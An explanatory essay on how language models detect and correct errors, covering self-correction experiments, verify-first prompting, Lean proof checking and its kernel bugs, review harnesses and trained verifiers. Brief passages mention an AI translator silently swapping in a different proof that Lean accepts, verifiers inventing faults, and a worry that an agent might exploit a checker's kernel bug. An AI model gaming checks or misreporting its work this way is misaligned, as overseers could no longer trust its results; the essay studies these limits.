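A model that overlooks an error in its own answer may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains the question and the wrong answer. The example model ended its reply without a correction in the first version, but corrected the user in the second.

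The "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For instance, a model has a blind spot of 64.5% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message but 28.4% of the time when the error is in its own reply. The average blind spot of 14 open non-reasoning models was also 64.5%, on questions that ranged from simple sums to multi-step mathematics problems. Put loosely, the models failed to correct in their own replies about two thirds of the errors that they could correct in a user's message.

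Tsui did not ask the models to review the answers, so this figure does not show how they respond to such a request. Tsui also planted the errors. When models had made errors themselves and left them uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them once the errors were presented as a user's. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on the share of those errors that the models knew enough to correct. The models may have been unable to recognise many of the others, whoever appeared to have written them.

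Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B answered correctly 4.5% of the time, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%. With reasoning on, it was correct 89.4% of the time. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or a negative one, where they corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than in the user's.

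Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In five collections used to train ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two reduced its blind spot by 76%. "Wait" may work because a correction is likely to follow it. But nearly every planted answer in this test was wrong, so the test measured how much "Wait" helps with wrong answers and could hardly detect how many right answers it would spoil.

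*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) ran the opposite test, which starts only from right answers. Seven models first wrote arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the questions normally, and if it was right, it then received one of its own arguments for a wrong option. At zero temperature and with reasoning modes off, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers.

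These arguments had no named author. When Nikeghbal and colleagues added a note that the model had produced the argument itself, the share rose for every model, by an average of 7.1 points, and from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1. With Tsui's results, this suggests that models are less critical of text that appears to be their own. That makes their existing errors harder to correct, and makes a bad argument against a right answer more persuasive when it appears to be theirs.

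Written working can also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the answer is disputed. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong answers to the arithmetic task, either alone or with a faulty derivation. Disputing the answer had 29 to 41 points less effect when the derivation was included. The model still corrected the faulty derivation in 38% to 57% of replies, and abandoned a sound one in only 4% to 6%.

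### A review in a fresh session

If earlier text makes a model less critical, leaving that text out might help. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model review them in four ways. The table gives precision (the percentage of reported faults that matched a planted error), recall (the percentage of planted errors found) and F1, which combines the two.

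| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, with the original instructions | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Song reported in March 2026 that a new session given only the finished text beat all three alternatives, but withdrew most of that claim in an updated version. The update excludes one of the three runs of the single same-session review because 92% of that run's fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the new session is clearly better than only one alternative, a second review in the same session.

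All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Their precision may be higher than measured, since a reported fault that matched no planted error could still be real. The new session's advantage was much smaller than Tsui's blind spot might suggest, perhaps because Song explicitly asked for a review in every condition, and such a request may already have much of the same effect as "Wait". Starting a new session takes little effort and may help with a long conversation, but this experiment doesn't show that it works better than one careful review in the old session.

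### Checking a guess before solving

A model can also check an answer before it produces its own. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, gave models a guess with each problem, said it might be wrong, and asked them to check it and then solve the problem. The guess was always 1 for mathematics and a random option for multiple-choice questions.

Their example is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people answer 10 cents. If the guess is $1 for the ball, the bat must cost $2 and the total is $3, which is wrong. Checking this guess makes the model write down both conditions before it solves the problem. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

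In Wu and Yao's comparison with ordinary step-by-step prompting, accuracy rose for all eight models. The table shows the results for three of them on GSM8K, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.0 → 87.2 | 59.8 → 65.6 | 30.8 → 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 → 88.6 | 45.6 → 52.6 | 27.1 → 30.3 |
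| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.9 → 95.8 | 75.6 → 78.8 | 42.4 → 44.9 |

The answers were between 22% and 46% longer, a modest increase for the gain in accuracy. The gain was smaller on the science questions, where checking a random option can't supply a missing fact. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% on those questions with this method, which Wu and Yao describe as about 30% fewer errors. The set has only 198 questions, so the model made about ten errors instead of fourteen, a difference that could easily be chance.

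Wu and Yao offer a proof that checking first can never lower the chance of a right answer. The proof assumes that the check reveals a condition the model would have overlooked and that the model then follows it, but neither always happens. In a problem about three-egg omelettes, one model rejected the guess and then counted the three eggs twice, which gave 21 dozen eggs instead of 7. Such failures were more common in smaller models.

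Hinting that the guess may be wrong does little harm here because the guess usually is wrong and isn't the model's own considered answer. Replacing the guess of 1 with 2025 made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from the act of checking. Supplying the right answer as the guess helped much more, but that requires the user to know the answer already.

For programming tasks, where a random guess would be useless, Wu and Yao had the model check its own first program without seeing its earlier reasoning, then solve the task again. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 81.1% to 90.2%. With ordinary self-correction, in which it also reread its reasoning, the model reached 85.9%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence that rereading earlier reasoning can keep a model from correcting an error.

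### Three review prompts for one problem

The bat-and-ball puzzle also shows how review prompts differ. Suppose a model has answered it, and the user doesn't know whether the answer is right.

| Review prompt | Implies an error | States what to check |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | Yes | No |
| "Find problems with your answer." | Yes | No |
| "Check that the prices add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00. Change the answer only if you can name the condition that fails." | No | Yes |

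If the model had answered 5 cents, which is correct, the first two prompts would push it away from that answer, and the second might lead it to report an error that isn't there. With the third prompt, it would calculate that the bat costs $1.05, find that both conditions hold and keep its answer. If it had answered 10 cents, the same check would put the bat at $1.10 and reveal the error, because the total would be $1.20 instead of $1.10.

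The strongest evidence is for leaving out any hint of an error, because Laban and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared several wordings on the same models and questions. The evidence for stating a criterion is less direct. It comes mainly from the large gains Stav and colleagues found on logic puzzles, where the model could test its answer against each clause, but many questions have no such list of conditions.

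Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to require the model to name an error before it changes anything. Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, used a related instruction, which told the model to modify an answer "only if it is clearly incorrect". With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1's average score on the 2024 exam rose from 68.3 to 76.3 out of 175 after this check. A version trained on past papers rose from 92.3 to 94.7, just above the pass mark of 93. But Shin tried no other wording, so the caution in the prompt may not have caused the gains.

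Models can also name errors that don't exist, as they often did in MatSciBench. Li found that naming a suspect step could make models less likely to repair an answer. Naming an error probably helps most when it refers to a condition in the question, as in the third prompt, because the model can then check the claimed error as well as the answer.

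## Proof checkers, separate reviewers and trained verifiers

A model that reviews its own answer judges it with the same knowledge that produced it, however carefully the user words the request. Other checks depend less on that model. A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules to every step, whoever wrote it. A separate reviewer, human or machine, starts from the finished text and may have knowledge that the first model lacks. A trained verifier is still a language model, and sometimes the same one that wrote the answer, but its developers have rewarded it in training for telling right answers from wrong ones.

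### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. Here is a very small one:

```
theorem twice (n : Nat) : ∃ k : Nat, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The part before the sign `:=` is the statement. It means that for every natural number n there is a natural number k with n + n = 2k. The second line is the proof. It uses n as the value of k, then calls `omega`, a program that looks for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers, to show that n + n = 2n. If the proof had used n + 1 instead, `omega` would have found no proof, because n + n never equals 2n + 2, and Lean would have reported an error.

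*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof in Lean has to pass a small component called the kernel. The `omega` tactic produces a complete derivation, which the kernel checks, so nobody has to trust `omega` itself. A proof from a language model goes through the same check, so a persuasive style can't get a bad step accepted.

The kernel also rejects steps that a mathematician would accept. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman shows the start of a proof that no fraction has the square 2. The code must prove that the fraction's numerator and denominator share no factor. This is true because Lean stores fractions in lowest terms, but Lean marks the line as an error because the code doesn't prove it correctly.

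When the kernel accepts a theorem, the statement follows from the axioms its proof uses. An author can still cheat by writing the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing step, or by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion, so readers need to check for both. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes how language-model agents formalised a theorem behind a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. The team's automated checks include 228 tests for unproved steps and 68 for extra axioms. The main theorem depends only on the three standard axioms Lean uses for classical mathematics.

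### Bugs in the checking program

The kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was wrong, but it passed both the kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker.

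de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a definition, and the version of nanoda that Kumar used skipped a different check. The false proof happened to need both gaps. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after somebody reported the kernel bug. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, which implies that an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developer had copied the design of that part, so its agreement with the kernel would have added nothing.

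Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical of independent checkers. Paulson knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel, and compares using them to towing a spare car that also breaks down. This is a fair description of the record, but false proofs pass a kernel so rarely that independent checkers have had few chances to catch one.

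Lean's developers have since made such an accident less likely. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and a single command runs them all. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which is somewhat circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if it affected this particular proof. Another new checker, con-ron, is a version of con-leche in a different programming language, and guards against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. When Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushing to check it used con-leche.

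Some users worried that an AI agent under pressure to produce a proof might look for a bug in the proof checker's kernel instead. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked. A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one is a more common problem.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

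Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to repair the theorem by requiring a to be positive, but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

A specialist can easily read a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of an AI-written library define the terms in its statement. The blog's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries in the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is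 right is that the proof checker accepted the proof, since a wrong entry would probably have made the theorem false.

Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

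A formal proof can also be too large for readers to check on their own computers. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of the real Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

People usually decide whether a formal statement is right by reading it. For the MIP∗ = RE project, the team and a coauthor of the original paper traced the main theorem's definitions back to Lean's most basic terms. *Fyan* (2026) automates part of this comparison. A language model records which parts of the formal statement correspond to the source and what is missing, and an ordinary program checks the record. On one test, this method caught 77.7% of the mismatched statements, more than a model that gave a direct verdict.

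Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can, without any notice, replace a faulty argument with a different one that Lean accepts. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how often translations go wrong. Even when the two proofs differ, the Lean proof establishes the result if the formal statement expresses it correctly, but the written proof remains unchecked and may contain errors.

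*LeanSide* (2026) shows the opposite error, in which a translated check rejects correct work. The system translates students' written proofs into Lean and tells them which steps hold. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs in its user studies fully correct. The system marked 11 of these as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs. It rarely accepted an incorrect one.

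### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came with a Lean version, which made its validity easier to check. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, was spending most of its effort comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

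They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Further checking in Lean would not have revealed this, because the theorem was valid as stated. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the proof after the submission passed them.

Its statement of 25 November also criticises the credit given to the earlier work behind the construction. A formal proof doesn't have to cite sources, and the kernel would accept a copied idea as readily as a new one. Here the experts who could judge the physics were also the people most likely to recognise whose work had been used.

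Some people objected to the committee keeping the material private during its review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, so that a result can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they concluded that the physics community should set such a policy, and they will not delay releases until it does. They published the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marked as unassessed and with a list of the problems they knew of.

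### Whether anyone understands the proof

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that even a perfect match between statement and intention would leave out the main thing, which is how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians do this by reading, criticising and generalising its proof until it becomes part of their working knowledge. They now call OpenAI's October release of 722 papers "industrial pollution" because the papers compete for limited human attention.

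Friedman's version of the objection is more personal. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this essentially an appeal to authority and doesn't think he knows they are true until he has studied them. Much the same could be said of most theorems a mathematician uses. Lean's verification is also better than most authorities because anyone with a large enough computer can re-run it.

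Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, separates knowing that a statement is true from understanding why, two goals that people in this dispute tend to merge. Knowing that a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof explains nothing. If an AI settled a question that had bothered Idrissi for years, he would want to know the answer, but he would consider the work unfinished until he understood what made it true. This seems right, and it means a proof checker can finish only part of the job. DeMillo and Lipton's argument shows that the remaining part is large and that people have to do it. It gives no reason to doubt a theorem whose statement experts have read and whose proof Lean has checked.

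### Reviewers inside a harness

Most answers are never checked in Lean, but a harness can still separate solving a problem from judging the solution. In July 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built an influential example for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, using the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role.

1. The model writes a solution and gets a second chance to improve it.
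2. In a new conversation, the model acts as a strict grader. It lists the faults it finds and separates outright errors from steps that merely lack justification.
3. The model revises the solution in response to the list, and the grader reads the new version.
4. The loop accepts a solution that passes five times in a row. If serious faults persist for ten rounds, it throws the solution away and starts again.

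The loop solved five of the six problems. The same model had earned about 32% of the points when other researchers picked the best of 32 ordinary attempts.

Requiring five passes in a row is a demanding test only if the grader's mistakes are independent. If the grader passes a flawed proof 30% of the time, at random, the proof has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, chance of passing all five times. A correct proof that passes 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance, which is tolerable because the loop can try again. Repetition doesn't help if the grader shares the misconception behind the flaw.

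ProofCouncil addresses this weakness by having one model criticise another's proofs. First Proof lists the models in the October version as GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. A critic from another company has had different training and should share fewer blind spots with the model that wrote the proof, but nobody has published a comparison that isolates this advantage.

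Anthropic's Siege used a single model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic supplied Siege as a skill, a package of written instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of task, with a program to run it on the test. In October, Siege submitted nothing on half of the problems. A model that is only asked to double-check its work must still give an answer, and the user can't tell a repaired answer from one that the model could neither defend nor fix.

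Unlike a single request to check, these systems use a reviewer that doesn't see the solver's working, is sometimes a different model, and can reject an attempt. They also make many more attempts. Most harnesses add all these features at once, so it is hard to say which matters most. *Fyan* offers a fairly clean comparison of two harnesses that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for all the work. Using Lean, the general-purpose harness proved 69 of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, while Fyan, which separates planning, logical review and proof-writing, proved 86. The difference comes from how the harness organised the work, but the project's summary doesn't show whether both harnesses used the same amount of computing.

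Separate reviewers are also limited by the quality of their checks. The harnesses in First Proof's June test tried to check their citations, yet Abouzaid and colleagues still found many citation failures. Confirming that a cited paper exists is far easier for a model than confirming that it contains the theorem in question, and noticing a missing citation is harder still.

When a model gives Idrissi a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. The models share errors, so he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation. Their objections are more useful, because he can examine each one on its merits.

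A harness can cost far more than a single attempt, and First Proof reports concerns that such costs could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. The extra spending makes most sense where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and no cheaper check exists, so it would be wasted on a calculation that a short program can confirm.

### Training a model to judge

Developers can also improve the judge itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems several times each, and a program labelled every answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. The model was then given a problem with one of its own answers and had to judge whether the answer was right. Training rewarded it only for correct judgements. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so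 always giving the same verdict would earn a reward only half the time.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the same models in the usual way, with rewards for solving the problems. The table shows how often each version correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
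| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge answers. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. Even the best judge in the table was wrong about 30% of the time.

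Training the models to judge answers also made them better at solving problems. Averaged over six sets of problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% after training as a judge and 38.9% after training as a solver. The judge-trained version wrote about a quarter as much text, but did worse on some of the sets, including the 2025 AIME competition (11.7% against 18.1%). One likely reason judging practice helps is that a model often has to solve the problem itself to tell whether a bare numerical answer is right.

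Proofs have no answer key, so the Chinese company DeepSeek started from experts' grades when it built DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. It trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade, with a larger reward for a closer prediction. But the verifier could predict a low grade correctly and still invent the faults. Models also invented faults when they reviewed materials-science problems in MatSciBench. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to judge whether the listed faults were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgment too.

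The verifier then graded proofs written by a model that also had to assess each proof itself. The model's reward depended on both the proof and the accuracy of the assessment, so admitting a flaw in a proof earned a higher reward than claiming the flawed proof was correct. Using a great deal of computation per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. The Olympiad result is better evidence because the Putnam solutions had been public for almost a year.

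Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, trained models for the whole cycle of criticism and revision. They first asked two reasoning models to criticise their own solutions to competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter model never produced an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in only 8.5% of cases. Both models often questioned themselves in their ordinary reasoning, but that is evidently a different skill from writing an informative critique.

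To create training examples, Xu and colleagues had stronger models solve a problem and then write a critique after being told whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, a model used the critique to try again, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer was correct. They trained on just 1,730 examples, some of which were ordinary solutions. The trained model then worked without an answer key. It read a summary of its previous solution, without the long working, wrote a critique, and stopped if it judged the answer correct. The smaller model could go through up to three rounds.

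The table compares versions of that smaller model. The version in the second row had no further training and was given a review prompt adapted from Tian and colleagues' experiment. The version in the third row was trained on solutions to the same questions but not on critiques.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7 | 43.7 | 85.6 | 48.9 |
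| Review prompt only | 58.7 | 42.9 | 87.8 | 52.6 |
| Trained on solutions | 57.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 56.3 |
| Trained to criticise and revise | 66.4 | 48.1 | 91.0 | 59.7 |

Learning to criticise and revise accounted for nearly all of the gain on the AIME problems, but about two thirds of the gain on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems, came from ordinary training. Xu and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 20.7% to 44.4% on graduate-level science questions with four options. The original model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of that rise may reflect a problem with the format of its answers. The revised answers also took more computing than single attempts.

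In all three projects, the models learned to judge from answer keys or experts' grades. Training turns a large amount of past external feedback into a skill that the model can use without more feedback. But the skill is most reliable on problems like those in the training data, and it can decay in use. Trained verifiers therefore need the continued independent audits that Idrissi recommends for AI systems in general, even those with excellent records, because a system may behave differently after an update or on a new subject.

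The table starts with the checks that depend least on the solver's judgement.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Any invalid step in a formal proof | A wrong formal statement, missing credit, and very rarely a false proof that exploits a kernel bug |
| Running a program or testing each condition | Wrong calculations and answers that break a stated condition | A problem set up wrongly, or conditions nobody thought to test |
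| Experts reading the formal statement | A theorem that is too weak, empty or different from the one announced | Mistakes hidden in thousands of lines of definitions |
| Expert referees reading the proof | Gaps, misused theorems, uncredited sources and lack of novelty | Subtle errors in polished text |
| Reviewer using a different model | Slips and some of the solver's misconceptions | Errors common to both models |
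| Same model in a new session | Slips that the earlier working made hard to notice | Misconceptions and missing knowledge |
| Majority vote of fresh attempts | Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next | Mistakes that most attempts share |
| Trained self-verifier | More of its own errors than an untrained model would find | Errors unlike those in its training |
| Plain request to double-check | Some slips, especially when the question states clear conditions | Most misunderstandings, and it may replace a right answer with a wrong one |
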